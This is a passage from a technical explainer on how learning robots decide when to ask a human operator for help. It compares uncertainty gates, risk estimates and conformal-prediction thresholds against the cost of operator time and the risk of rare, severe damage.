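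Hoque and colleagues tested both rules on a real robot that had to smooth, align and fold a piece of fabric, with ten attempts for each. Plain copying never succeeded. With SafeDAgger's rule, the robot succeeded twice and control switched 53 times. With LazyDAgger's rule, it succeeded eight times and control switched 21 times.

LazyDAgger failed twice, both times because the robot did not ask when its action was far from what the operator would have done. Three of SafeDAgger's eight failures had the same cause. The two methods share the rule for asking, so that rule failed to trigger a necessary request in 5 of 20 attempts, which with fabric results in a badly folded cloth.

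A robot can also look for disagreement among several policies of its own. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, train several neural networks on the same task and treat the spread of their proposed actions as a measure of doubt, much as Kahn and colleagues did with collision scores. According to *CubeDAgger* (2025), the robot acts only if

|a − ā| ≤ Δ and σ ≤ σ_max

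where a is the operator's action, ā the average of the networks' proposals, σ their standard deviation, and Δ and σ_max the thresholds.

Suppose five networks each output a speed for the workshop robot. In the usual aisle the speeds are 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 metres per second, with a standard deviation of 0.06. Beside the workbench they are 0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 1.0 and 1.2, with a standard deviation of 0.36. If σ_max is 0.2, the robot gives up control at the workbench but keeps it in the aisle, provided its speed there is close enough to the operator's.

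The first condition requires the operator to supply an action at every step, so this form of the rule makes training safer but doesn't save her time. Later researchers have also used a simpler version in which the robot calls her whenever the spread is too large.

### Novelty and estimated risk

The spread tends to be large where the robot lacks data, but a familiar situation can also be difficult. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of moving an eating utensil close to a person's mouth. The robot may have done this hundreds of times, and its networks may agree closely, but there is little room for error.

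ThriftyDAgger calculates two scores and has the robot ask a person for help if either is too high. The *novelty* score is the variance of the actions its networks propose. The *risk* score is 1 − Q, where Q is a learned estimate of how likely the robot is to complete the task from its present state, with later success counting for less. Q is unreliable far from the data it was trained on, so the robot asks for help when the novelty score is high, even if the risk score is low.

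The risk score measures failure to finish the task, not damage. A robot that knocks someone's elbow but still delivers its drum counts as successful unless the designer's definition of success excludes such contact. The score also can't be used directly as a probability in the break-even rule, because it depends on how far away success is. If success counts for 1% less with each step of delay, a certain success 100 steps away gives a Q of about 0.37 and a risk score of about 0.63. Hoque and colleagues need the score only to separate riskier states from safer ones.

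The program sets the thresholds according to how often the operator is willing to receive requests. If the operator accepts requests on 1% of steps, the program sets the risk threshold so that 1% of the states the robot has visited score above it, and sets the novelty threshold the same way. In one test, novelty triggered a request on 1.15% of steps and risk on 0.79%.

This budget depends on the operator's available time rather than the damage the robot can do. Hoque and colleagues suggest lowering it at night, when fewer operators are available. By the break-even rule, that is a good reason to make fewer requests when the robot might drop a load, but hardly any reason to make fewer when it might hit someone. If 3% of the robot's steps are dangerous and scattered through the day, two scores that each select 1% of steps will leave at least a third of the dangerous steps without a request.

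In the main experiment, a simulated arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. Each method started from the same 30 demonstrations and trained for 10,000 steps with an operator on call. After training with each method, the robot attempted the task alone 100 times. It succeeded 73 times with ThriftyDAgger, 57 with HG-DAgger, 48 with LazyDAgger and 24 with SafeDAgger, which was no better than plain copying. Removing either the novelty score or the risk score from ThriftyDAgger reduced its successes to 49.

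When the trained robot could still call for help, it succeeded in all 20 attempts using both the novelty and risk scores, 18 of 20 using novelty alone, and 12 of 20 using risk alone. On a real surgical robot that had to route a cable around four pegs, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts without help and all 15 with help.

Both scores depend only on the present state and the robot's proposed action, so they can rise before anything goes wrong. But in one state that ThriftyDAgger marked as risky, the ring was already wedged against the side of the cylinder. The operator can still free a wedged ring, but a high risk score comes too late if the arm is already pressing somebody against a wall.

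### Learning when an expert would step in

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, argue that uncertainty is often the wrong signal, and give two examples from simulated driving. In one, the car ahead suddenly turns right and the expert takes over, but the learner's uncertainty stays below the threshold for requesting help. In the other, a well-trained learner is handling a curve correctly, but its uncertainty triggers a request even though the expert sees no need to intervene.

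The Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM) is meant to predict the expert's decision directly. It trains a scoring function on situations where the expert has given a demonstration. The expert's own action gets a target score of −1, and the learner's proposed action gets +1 if it differs by more than a set amount. As the learner improves, fewer of its actions get the high target, so the scores fall and the learner asks less often. The learner asks when an action scores above a threshold, which is set so that only 5% of its actions exceed it in situations it has already met.

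A second part of the training passes scores back to earlier actions. An action that leads to a state where the expert would probably intervene also gets a higher score, so the gate can trigger before the learner makes its mistake. When Cai and colleagues removed this part, the success rate in driving fell from 82% to 57%.

Each method had a budget of 2,000 steps of expert attention. After training, AIM reached its destination in 82% of test drives, compared with 60% for EnsembleDAgger and 58% for ThriftyDAgger. The expert reached it in 84%. On a simplified road with a row of traffic cones and a roadblock, AIM asked only near the obstacles, while ThriftyDAgger also asked frequently on straight, clear stretches.

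These results depend heavily on the expert, which was a trained program. Cai and colleagues ran no tests with human operators, who may react late or disagree about when to intervene, and they assume that the expert always acts correctly. Like SafeDAgger, AIM takes its labels from differences in action, so its score doesn't measure how much harm a wrong action would cause. The two driving examples are single moments, so they show that uncertainty and the need for help can diverge, but not how often.

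### Handing over at grasp and release

A robot can also ask whenever it is about to take a certain kind of action, whether or not it is uncertain. *Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to a *vision-language-action model*, a large pretrained policy that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot motion. The researchers observe that these models often interpret the task correctly and reach the right object, but then fail at the moment of contact. Their robot therefore moves through open space by itself and hands over control when it is about to grasp or release something.

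The gate makes the robot ask for help only when two conditions hold at once. First, a small neural network, which uses the image from a camera on the robot's wrist, must estimate that the gripper is likely to open or close soon. Second, the policy must be about to move the gripper. Without the second condition, the robot would ask whenever it passed close to an object. When both conditions hold, the robot suspends the gripper's movement and the user guides it with a joystick. The user can also take over at any other time.

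Song and colleagues had 17 people with no experience of the system use a robot to open a drawer and put four objects in their places, including a marker pen, which had to go into a cup. The robot completed on average 13.7% of these five subtasks with spoken commands alone, 91.3% with Assistron, and 96.3% with the joystick alone. With Assistron, users gave active input by joystick or voice for 56.5% of the time, or about 183 seconds per session, compared with 306 seconds with the joystick alone.

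The gate fires in time to prevent dropped loads, because the gripper stays closed until the user acts. In one trial, the robot had picked up the pen but couldn't find the cup, and was about to release the pen in the wrong place. The gate fired first, and the user steered the pen to the cup. The gate can't detect such errors, but it fires before every release, including the wrong ones.

This gate does nothing about collisions on the way. The workshop robot keeps its gripper closed as it carries a drum past the workbench, so the gate would not trigger even if the arm were heading for someone's face. In Song and colleagues' study, users had to notice such problems themselves, for instance when the robot stayed at an open drawer instead of going to fetch a grape.

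The detector can also miss a grasp or release. It correctly classified 81.2% of more than 12,000 test images, counting the two seconds before each gripper movement as the time to hand over. The policy never changes, so this help doesn't make the robot better at later tasks.

### Waiting for lost progress

*Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) bases its gate on task progress. A pretrained model, Robometer-4B, uses the camera images and the written instruction to estimate how much of the task is complete, from 0 to 1. The gate then calculates the rank correlation between these estimates and time, which is +1 if the estimates rise throughout, −1 if they fall throughout, and close to 0 if there is no clear trend.

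The gate calls the operator in either of two cases:

- Over the last 75 estimates, the correlation is below −0.9 and progress has dropped by at least 0.05 from its highest point. This detects losses such as a dropped object.
- Over the last 225 estimates, the correlation is below 0. This detects a robot that is stuck, for example because it keeps missing its grasp.

The minimum drop prevents false alarms. If progress falls steadily from 0.600 to 0.596, the correlation is −1, but the change is too small to matter.

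Li and colleagues recorded 200 attempts on each of four simulated tasks. They used 50 to train the competing gates that needed training and scored every gate on the other 150. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failed attempts in which the gate fired and the share of successful attempts in which it did not. Reward-DAgger's best balanced accuracy was at least 0.96 on every task, higher than any competitor's.

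How useful this is depends on how rare failures are. If 10 of the workshop's 1,000 daily tasks fail and the gate correctly identifies 96% of failures and 96% of successes, it will miss a failure every two or three days. It will also call the operator about 40 times a day for tasks that are going well.

Higher accuracy also takes longer. For a balanced accuracy of at least 0.80, the gate fired on average 18 to 22% of the way through the time allowed for a failed attempt. For 0.95, it fired 30 to 45% of the way through. Li and colleagues measured these times from the start of the attempt because it is hard to say exactly when a failure begins. The times therefore do not show how long the gate took to detect a failure once it had begun.

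However, the rule has a minimum delay. Suppose the progress estimates rise until a drum slips, then fall steadily, with every estimate after the slip lower than all those before it. At least 48 of the 75 estimates must come after the slip before the correlation drops below −0.9. At ten estimates a second, that takes almost five seconds, while a drum falls one metre in less than half a second.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method is "reactive rather than preemptive" and say that this limits its use where the risk is high or failures are hard to recover from. It is better suited to failures that the operator can repair, such as a missed grasp or a block that has fallen over. They also tested it on a real arm controlled by a vision-language-action model, training the policy on human corrections over two rounds. The table gives the success rate when the robot worked alone:

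| Task | Before training | Reward-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack two blocks | 65% | 80% | 55% | 70% |
| Put a marker into a cup | 20% | 40% | 25% | 40% |
| Move bread from toaster to bowl | 35% | 45% | 50% | 30% |
| Take two objects out of a basket | 75% | 90% | 80% | 80% |

Diff-DAgger measures uncertainty by how badly the policy reconstructs its own proposed action after noise is added. Diff-DAgger and ThriftyDAgger often interrupted attempts that were going well, especially in the early rounds. Reward-DAgger had the highest return on human effort in nine of twelve comparisons. Li and colleagues calculate this return by dividing the success rate with help available by 1 + h, where h is the share of attempts in which the operator intervenes. Each rate comes from only 20 attempts, so a gap of ten percentage points is a difference of two attempts.

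### How often the robots asked

The asking rates below are not directly comparable, because the researchers counted different things. For the ring, cable and fabric tasks, the rate is the operator's actions divided by all actions. The ring and cable figures cover successful attempts only.

| Task | Method | What the rate counts | Asking rate | Success alone | Success with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
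| Ring over cylinder, simulated | SafeDAgger | Operator's share of steps in training | 18% | 24% | 85% |
| | LazyDAgger | Same | 11% | 48% | 55% |
| | HG-DAgger | Same | 17% | 57% | 100% |
| | ThriftyDAgger | Same | 42% | 73% | 100% |
| Cable routing, real robot | ThriftyDAgger | Same | 25% | 80% | 100% |
| Fabric folding, real robot | SafeDAgger | Operator's share of actions after training | 24% | 0% | 20% |
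| | LazyDAgger | Same | 48% | 0% | 80% |
| Driving, simulated | EnsembleDAgger | Expert's share of steps in training | 55% | 60% | not reported |
| | ThriftyDAgger | Same | 21% | 58% | not reported |
| | AIM | Same | 24% | 82% | not reported |
| Four rooms with doors, simulated | EnsembleDAgger | Same | 36% | 38% | not reported |
| | ThriftyDAgger | Same | 27% | 42% | not reported |
| | AIM | Same | 9% | 63% | not reported |
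| Arranging a table, real robot | Assistron | Share of time with active user input | 56.5% | 13.7% of subtasks | 91.3% of subtasks |

The rate at which a robot asks for help can differ greatly depending on whether it counts takeovers or the steps the operator performs. In the ring task, ThriftyDAgger kept roughly to a budget of 1%, which limits how often the operator has to take over. She still performed 42% of the steps because she stayed in control for many steps each time. An operator who reads the 1% as a share of her working time will greatly underestimate her workload.

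Rates also fall after training. In the cable task, the operator performed 25% of the steps during training and about 2% afterwards, when she was still on call.

A low rate does not show that a gate is good. In the ring task, LazyDAgger had the lowest rate but succeeded in only 11 of 20 attempts with help available, so it probably asked too seldom or gave up control too briefly. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, note that fewer interventions may reduce cost, but that withholding necessary help can make the robot less safe or keep it from finishing the task.

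The table also doesn't show how much damage the robots did, because most of the experiments recorded only whether the robot finished the task. A gate that raises task success from 60% to 80% could leave the rate of collisions with people unchanged. Cai and colleagues also tracked a safety cost in the driving test, and AIM's was the lowest.

### Confident mistakes

All of these gates can fail to trigger while the robot makes a serious mistake. Networks trained on similar data can make the same error, and then the spread of their outputs is small. If every drum in the recordings was empty, all five networks will output the same quick lift for a full drum.

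A classifier that predicts disagreement has a similar weakness, because it learns from situations for which the program already has the operator's action. The missed calls in the fabric experiment show that it can fail on a real robot after 20 demonstrations. Adding a risk estimate helps if the robot has failed in similar situations before, but a robot that has never hit anyone has no such failures to learn from.

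The break-even probability limits how many dangerous cases a gate may miss. Suppose that the workshop robot would hit someone on one task in 1,000 if it never asked, and that the operator always prevents a collision when called in time. To reduce the chance of a collision to the break-even probability of one in 100,000, the gate must call the operator in time in at least 99% of the dangerous cases. If it missed a quarter of them, as the asking rule did in the fabric experiment, the chance would be one in 4,000 and the expected loss would be 25 units per task, compared with 1 unit for each demonstration.

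Combining gates that fail for different reasons can reduce misses. The workshop robot could hand over before every release of a heavy load, ask on unfamiliar routes and use lost progress to detect repairable failures. Adding gates also increases false alarms, and it helps less if the gates share a blind spot. For example, if the camera cannot see behind the workbench, every gate that relies on its images can miss a problem there.

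### Thresholds that go out of date

A gate that works now may fail after more training. Suppose the workshop's designers set the spread threshold at 0.2 metres per second, when a typical spread was 0.1. After many more demonstrations, the networks agree closely on most routes, and the typical spread falls to 0.02. A new situation with a spread of 0.15 is now well above typical but still below the threshold, so the robot doesn't ask.

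A robot can also ask when it doesn't need to. Cai and colleagues found that ThriftyDAgger kept asking in the same places after the learner had mastered them, which wasted the expert's time.

Setting the threshold from a budget avoids some of this, because the program can recalculate the threshold from the robot's latest scores. But a budget of 1% always selects roughly the highest-scoring 1% of states, so a nearly perfect robot will ask needlessly, and a poor one will act alone in many situations where it should ask.

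Gates that depend on the policy may also need new data after every update. Li and colleagues recorded 50 additional attempts in simulation after each round of training to recalibrate or retrain three of the competing gates. They left these three out of the real-robot tests because calibration with only 20 attempts was highly unstable. Every additional attempt with a dangerous robot carries a risk, and the robot has to make these attempts under the new policy before anyone knows whether the gate works.

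Reward-DAgger avoids this problem because its progress estimates come from images and instructions, not from the policy. Li and colleagues used the same settings in every round and on all eight tasks, four simulated and four real. Tuning those settings still required varied data. When the researchers tuned them on one simulated task and tested them on three others, balanced accuracy fell by an average of 1.6 to 7.7 percentage points, depending on how much accuracy they were willing to trade for speed. Tuning on three tasks and testing on a fourth removed nearly all of that loss.

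## Can the asking threshold be tied to a stated level of risk?

Designers usually tune a gate's threshold by hand or set it by how many requests the operator will accept. Neither method limits how often the robot acts alone when it should have asked. *Conformal prediction*, which Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer set out in *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (2005), can provide such a limit. It uses cases held out from the policy's training to set a threshold so that errors on new cases occur no more often than a stated rate ε. It works with any policy, however inaccurate, but a small ε requires many held-out cases.

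### From held-out cases to a threshold

Suppose that when something blocks its way, the workshop robot can pass on the left, pass on the right or wait. Its policy gives each option a confidence, and the three add up to 1. The designers calibrate the robot as follows:

1. They collect 19 held-out cases, and the operator names the right option in each.
2. They score each case as 1 minus the confidence that the policy gave to the right option.
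3. They take the highest of the 19 scores, say 0.8, as the threshold.
4. In a new case, the robot keeps every option with a score of at most 0.8, which means a confidence of at least 0.2. If exactly one option remains, the robot takes it. Otherwise it asks.

In the usual aisle, the confidences might be 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, so the robot acts. On the detour, they might be 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10, which leaves two options, so the robot asks the operator which side to take.

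If the old and new cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that they were equally likely to occur in any order, the score of the new case's right option is equally likely to have any rank among the 20 scores. The robot drops the right option only if its score is higher than all 19 old scores, and the chance of that is at most 1 in 20. If the operator always answers correctly, the robot therefore makes the wrong choice in at most 5% of new cases.

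With n cases, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − ε) rounded up:

| Cases (n) | Permitted error rate (ε) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 5% | 19th lowest score, the highest of all |
| 99 | 5% | 95th lowest score |
| 99 | 1% | 99th lowest score, the highest of all |
| 19 | 1% | none, because there is no 20th score |

More cases also make the result more dependable. The 5% is an average over all the sets of cases the designers might have collected, and the set they did collect may be an unlucky one. With 19 cases, one set in 100 gives the robot a true error rate above 21%, and with 99 cases that figure falls to 11%.

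### How many cases rare damage requires

The method's main limit, shown in the last row of the table, is that a usable threshold requires at least 1/ε − 1 cases. That is 19 cases for an error rate of 5%, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. With fewer cases, the guarantee still holds, but the robot has to keep every option and ask every time.

For the workshop's break-even probability of 0.00001, the designers need 99,999 cases, or about 100 days of work at 1,000 tasks a day. If finding the right answer in each case takes a demonstration, the cases use up 99,999 units, about as many as the collision they are meant to prevent.

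The designers need fewer calibration cases if most errors are harmless. If at most one wrong choice in 1,000 leads to a collision, an error rate of 1% keeps the chance of a collision at or below 0.00001, and 99 cases are enough. But the designers need another source for the one-in-1,000 figure, because the calibration cases record only which option was right.

They could also calibrate on dangerous cases alone. In the earlier example of a robot that would hit someone on one task in 1,000, the gate had to catch 99% of those tasks, and 99 dangerous cases are enough to set a threshold that does this. But collecting 99 such cases would take about 99,000 tasks. Staging them with a dummy would be quicker, but the guarantee would then apply only to cases that resemble the staged ones.

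### Choosing from a list of steps

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, the first well-known use of this method for robots that ask. It is built for robots that plan with a language model. The model writes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then rates all five. If only one option passes the conformal threshold, the robot carries it out. Otherwise a human picks from the options that remain, which is much less work than giving a demonstration.

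For example, someone might tell the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. If both options pass the threshold, the robot asks which bowl the person means.

When a task has several steps, limiting the error rate of each step is not enough. With a 5% error rate per step, a robot would go wrong in about 40% of ten-step tasks if the errors were independent. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole sequences and score each sequence by the model's lowest confidence in any correct step. They used 400 calibration cases and made the threshold strict enough that the stated error rate would hold for 99% of the calibration sets they might have drawn.

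The table shows their results on real robots. "Simple Set" adds options, from highest confidence to lowest, until their combined confidence passes a fixed level. It does not use conformal calibration.

| Task | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food, target 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% of trials |
| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
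| Kitchen tasks, target 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials |
| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo met its target for the plan both times, but it asked in most trials. The target controls the error rate, while the asking rate depends on how good the model is. When Ren and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, which preferred some answer letters to others regardless of content, the share of correct plans stayed at 87%, but the share of trials in which KnowNo asked for help rose from 67% to 86%. A stronger model should be able to meet the same target with fewer requests.

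In the kitchen, the robot completed only 76% of tasks, short of the 85% target. The guarantee covers the choice of step but not the movement of the arm, so a robot that chooses the right bowl may still drop it. KnowNo also counts every wrong choice as one error, whether it is heating the metal bowl, which could start a fire, or putting an apple in the wrong bin, which does little harm.

Labelling the 400 written scenarios for single-step tasks took about 1.5 hours. At that speed, labelling 99,999 would take about 375 hours, which a company could manage. It would be harder to collect that many scenarios that resemble the robot's future work.

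### When the operator changes her ways

KnowNo's calibration cases go out of date if the right answer changes. Suppose the operator has always passed the workbench at half a metre, but after a near miss she starts to leave a full metre. The robot's networks still agree on half a metre, so a gate that relies on their disagreement won't call her.

Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, update the robot's uncertainty during the work. Their method, ConformalDAgger, puts an interval around each action that the robot proposes. Whenever the operator acts, it checks whether her action was inside the interval and adjusts the width q:

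q_new = q + (γ/p) · (err − α)

Here err is 1 if her action was outside and 0 if it was inside, α is the permitted share of misses, γ sets the size of the adjustment, and p is the probability that the robot receives an answer at that step.

Suppose the robot proposes 1 metre per second with q = 0.2, so the interval runs from 0.8 to 1.2. Let α be 10%, γ be 0.1 and p be 1. If the operator chooses 0.5, her action is a miss and q rises by 0.09. If she chooses 1.1, her action is a hit and q falls by 0.01. One miss therefore cancels nine hits, and the width settles where about one action in ten is a miss. If the robot receives an answer on only a fifth of steps, dividing by p makes each adjustment five times as large to compensate.

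This method doesn't require new cases to resemble old ones, but its guarantee applies only in the long run. In the example, if scores can't exceed 1, the share of misses after T steps is within 11/T of the 10% target. The gap can therefore be as large as 11 percentage points after 100 steps, and it takes 1.1 million steps to bring that limit down to 0.001 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that robots usually work for a limited time. A robot can also meet a long-run average by missing often at first and becoming cautious later, so the guarantee offers little protection against injury from an early miss.

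The guarantee doesn't cover the decision to ask either. The robot asks when the interval is wider than a second threshold, which Zhao and colleagues tuned by hand so that the robot would ask few questions at the start. The 10% limit therefore applies to how often the operator's action is outside the interval, not to how often the robot acts when it should have asked.

ConformalDAgger responds quickly when the expert's behavior changes. In simulation, a robot arm carried a cup to a destination that a simulated expert changed partway through. In the episode when the destination changed, the expert's share of steps rose from about 20% to about 60%, compared with about 30% under EnsembleDAgger. The minimum was about 20% because the simulated expert stepped in at random on a fifth of steps. When the expert did not change, the robot asked about equally often under both methods. In a test with a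 real arm wiping a whiteboard, the operator switched from straight strokes to a zigzag, and the robot again asked more often under ConformalDAgger than under EnsembleDAgger. Its zigzag after retraining was also more distinct under ConformalDAgger.

### Asking a question or handing over

KnowNo assumes that the arm can carry out any step the robot chooses. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, remove this assumption by calibrating the planner and the arm's policy together. Their method, Uncertainty-Aware Policy Steering, works in four steps:

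1. The policy proposes ten movements, and a network trained on earlier attempts predicts the camera images that would follow from each.
2. A vision-language model describes each predicted result in words. The program merges duplicates and adds "none of the above".
3. The model rates the descriptions against the instruction, and a conformal threshold removes the unlikely ones.
4. If one movement remains, the robot makes it. If several options remain, it asks the person a question in words. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the operator to take over, and it trains on her corrections.

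The model was often too confident. When it was told to put a block in the hole on the user's "dominant-hand side" and all ten movements led to the right-hand hole, it did not account for the possibility that the user was left-handed. Conformal calibration can compensate for overconfidence, but only by keeping more options, which leads to unnecessary questions. Yuan and colleagues therefore have the model list what the user might mean, estimate how likely each meaning is, and rate the movements separately for each one.

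They calibrated with 80 cases, half of them ambiguous, for a target of 85%. By the 1/ε − 1 rule, 80 cases are too few to support an error rate below about 1.2%. The rate in the comparison below is the operator's share of steps, with each question asked in words counted as one step.

| Task | Policy steering | HG-DAgger (operator watches and decides) | EnsembleDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a block, real robot | 5% | 6% | 26% |
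| Putting a cup in a bin, real robot | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| Placing a nut on a peg, simulated | 5.8% | 20% | 27% |

On block insertion, the difference between 5% and 6% is small, and its importance depends on how much work each question requires. The rates also leave out the time the operator spends watching with HG-DAgger. The gap is much larger for EnsembleDAgger, whose networks can disagree about how to move even when every proposed movement would succeed.

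The guarantee assumes that the descriptions match what would really happen, so it doesn't cover mistakes by the prediction network.

### False alarms and missed failures

Thresholds also differ in which kind of error they limit. *AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) calibrates a gate for two-armed robots on successful demonstrations alone. The gate compares the current images and planned movements with those in the training records, and rejects a plan if either match would fall in the worst 5% of the calibration data. After two rejections in a row, the operator takes over. Calibrating the gate this way limits how often it rejects behaviour like the demonstrations, but not how often it misses a failure, because the calibration data contain no failures.

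Tang and Zhi do not claim a guaranteed error rate. They use only six held-out demonstrations per task, and if each counts as one case, the lowest error rate conformal prediction could guarantee is one in seven. Each demonstration yields many scores, but scores from neighbouring moments are too similar to count as separate cases.

The gate nevertheless worked well. Over seven real tasks, mean success without help rose from 30.9% to 80.0% after two rounds of training on the operator's corrections, which took an average of 123 seconds of her time per task. If she chose when to take over, success reached 68.6% and she spent 180 seconds per task. Giving ten more full demonstrations per task instead raised success to only 56.0% and took her about 466 seconds.

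In a separate test, Tang and Zhi moved a box by 5 centimetres in ten attempts so that the robot would miss its grasp. The gate called the operator every time and raised no false alarms in ten normal attempts. A call counted as correct if it came no later than three seconds after the failed grasp. That delay is acceptable when the robot misses a box, but a call after the failure would be too late to prevent an injury to a person.

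*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey, distinguishes between formal guarantees, statistical support and empirical safety heuristics. AutoIntervene belongs in the last group. The survey also describes interventions triggered by uncertainty as immature.

In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) limit both kinds of error together. Their gate is a *probe*, a small network that reads a vision-language-action model's internal activations and outputs a failure score at each step. They train it only on the part of each failed attempt before the failure, so that it learns what precedes a failure. An alarm counts as a detection only if it comes no later than the failure.

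A method called Learn then Test sets the threshold. The designer states the highest acceptable rate of false alarms and the lowest acceptable rate of timely detections. The method keeps a threshold only if the calibration data support, with 90% confidence, that it meets both limits. If no threshold qualifies, the method returns none, and the designer learns before deployment that the probe is not good enough.

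This happened in 4 to 7 of 14 simulated runs, depending on the target. In the other runs, both limits held on new attempts at familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, the limit on false alarms held in 40 to 86% of runs and the limit on detections in 57 to 90%. A standard conformal method always returned a threshold, but it met its false-alarm target in only 57 to 71% of runs on familiar tasks and at most 21% on unfamiliar ones. With so few runs, these percentages are rough, but they show how much a guarantee can weaken when new cases differ from old ones. This matters because a robot most needs to ask on unfamiliar tasks.

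Limits that sound strict may still be too loose when damage is rare. Suppose a probe detects 90% of the one in 1,000 tasks on which the workshop robot would hit someone, and raises false alarms on 10% of the others. Fewer than one in 100 alarms would be real. When the probe raises no alarm, the chance of a collision is still about 0.00011, which is 11 times the break-even probability, so by the break-even rule the robot should still ask.

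### An average over easy and hard tasks

An error rate of 1% allows ten errors in a day's 1,000 tasks. If ten of those tasks pass the workbench, the robot could get all ten wrong and still meet the target, as long as it got the others right. To limit errors at the workbench, the designers would have to calibrate on workbench cases alone, and they would need 99 of them for a 1% error rate, or about ten days' worth.

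The break-even rule requires the chance of damage on the specific task at hand. *VLAConf*, by Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026), estimates a related quantity, the chance that the current attempt will succeed. It assigns a random list of +1s and −1s to each moment in the successful demonstrations and trains a small network to predict the list from the robot's situation. If the same situation occurs n times, each time with a new list, the best prediction is the average of those lists, and the mean square of its entries is about 1/n. A large output therefore indicates an unfamiliar situation. A two-parameter curve, fitted to attempts with known outcomes, converts this output into a probability of success.

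Such a probability can be accurate on average without helping the robot decide when to ask. In simulation, Huang and colleagues compared VLAConf with a predictor that gave the average success rate for every attempt. The constant predictor was off by an average of 1.7 percentage points, against 6.2 for VLAConf. But for a random pair of one failed and one successful attempt, VLAConf gave the failed one the lower chance of success 88% of the time, while the constant predictor always gave both the same chance.

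On a real arm, the average error ranged from 5 points for putting a toy duck in a cooker to 16 for folding a towel. This may be accurate enough for the workshop's threshold of 1/5 for a dropped load, but it is far too coarse for a threshold of 1/100,000.

Huang and colleagues also used the risk estimates to choose which of 300 simulated attempts should get help from an expert program. Without help, 88.7% succeeded. Helping the riskiest 10% raised success to 94.7%, while helping a random 9% raised it to 89.7%. Helping 30% resulted in 92.0% success, eight fewer successful attempts than helping 10%. The researchers ranked the attempts by the highest risk estimate in each complete recording, which a working robot would not have when it had to decide. Their analysis, which they call retrospective, therefore shows that the estimates contain useful information but not how well a robot could use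 them while working.

### Limiting expected loss

*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) extends conformal prediction from error rates to losses, so a collision can count for more than a dropped load. Let λ be how cautious the robot is, with a higher λ meaning that it asks more often. The designers work out the loss for each of n recorded tasks at each λ, then choose the lowest λ for which

(total loss on the n tasks + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

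where B is the largest possible loss on one task and α the permitted average. Adding B treats the next task as if it went as badly as possible. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves that the expected loss on a new task is then at most α, if the tasks are exchangeable and more caution never increases the loss on any of them. Ordinary conformal prediction is the special case in which every error counts as a loss of 1.

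Suppose each dropped load counts as a loss of B = 5 units and the limit is 0.05 units per task. With 1,999 recorded tasks, the total loss may be at most 0.05 × 2,000 − 5 = 95 units, or 19 drops. The robot can therefore use the least cautious setting at which it would have dropped no more than 19 loads in those tasks.

Even if the recorded tasks include no loss, the formula requires n to be at least B/α − 1. That is 99 tasks for drops and 99,999 for collisions, with B = 100,000 and a limit of 1 unit per task, the same as before. Weighing the damage therefore changes what the threshold controls, but it doesn't reduce the number of cases needed for rare, severe harm.

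The requirement that more caution never increases the loss also rules out the most obvious use, which is to limit the combined loss from damage and asking. Asking loses 1 unit even on a task that the robot would have done without loss on its own, so more caution can increase the combined loss. *Conformal Risk Control* shows that when the requirement fails, the expected loss can be arbitrarily close to the maximum. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes a repair that replaces the loss at each setting with the largest loss at that setting or any more cautious one. But at the most cautious setting the robot asks every time and loses at least 1 unit per task, so after the repair no setting can meet a limit below 1.

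*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the guarantee depends on stability, which roughly means that adding or removing one recorded task changes the result little. If the loss never rises as the robot becomes more cautious, stability is automatic. For other losses, designers would have to prove it separately. A simpler solution for the workshop is to limit only the expected damage and let the robot ask as seldom as that limit allows.

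Even then, the designers must know what the robot would have done to each load and each person at every level of caution, including levels at which it would not have asked. For dropped loads, they can find this out by letting the robot act and counting the drops. For collisions, they have to rely on a simulator, or on an operator who stops the robot at the last moment and judges whether it would have hit someone.

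## What does human help cost, and what if it comes late or is wrong?

In the workshop example so far, nearly every demonstration has cost 1 unit, and the operator has mostly come at once and made no mistakes. On a real site, the cost includes the operator's time, her attention while nothing happens, the interruption to her other work, the output lost while robots are stopped, and any damage during the delay. It also depends on how many other robots are calling, so the same request can cost much more at 10:05 than at 10:00.

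### Operator time

Most of the recent figures are for teleoperation, in which a person moves the robot by remote control while it records. *Real2Sem2Real* (2026) reports about 48 seconds of operator time per demonstration, including the time to reset the scene, so 150 demonstrations take about two hours. In *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026), teleoperation took two people and produced 38 demonstrations per person-hour, or about 95 seconds of human time each. Only about 22 of those seconds ended up in the recording. The workshop's two minutes per demonstration is therefore reasonable for a short task.

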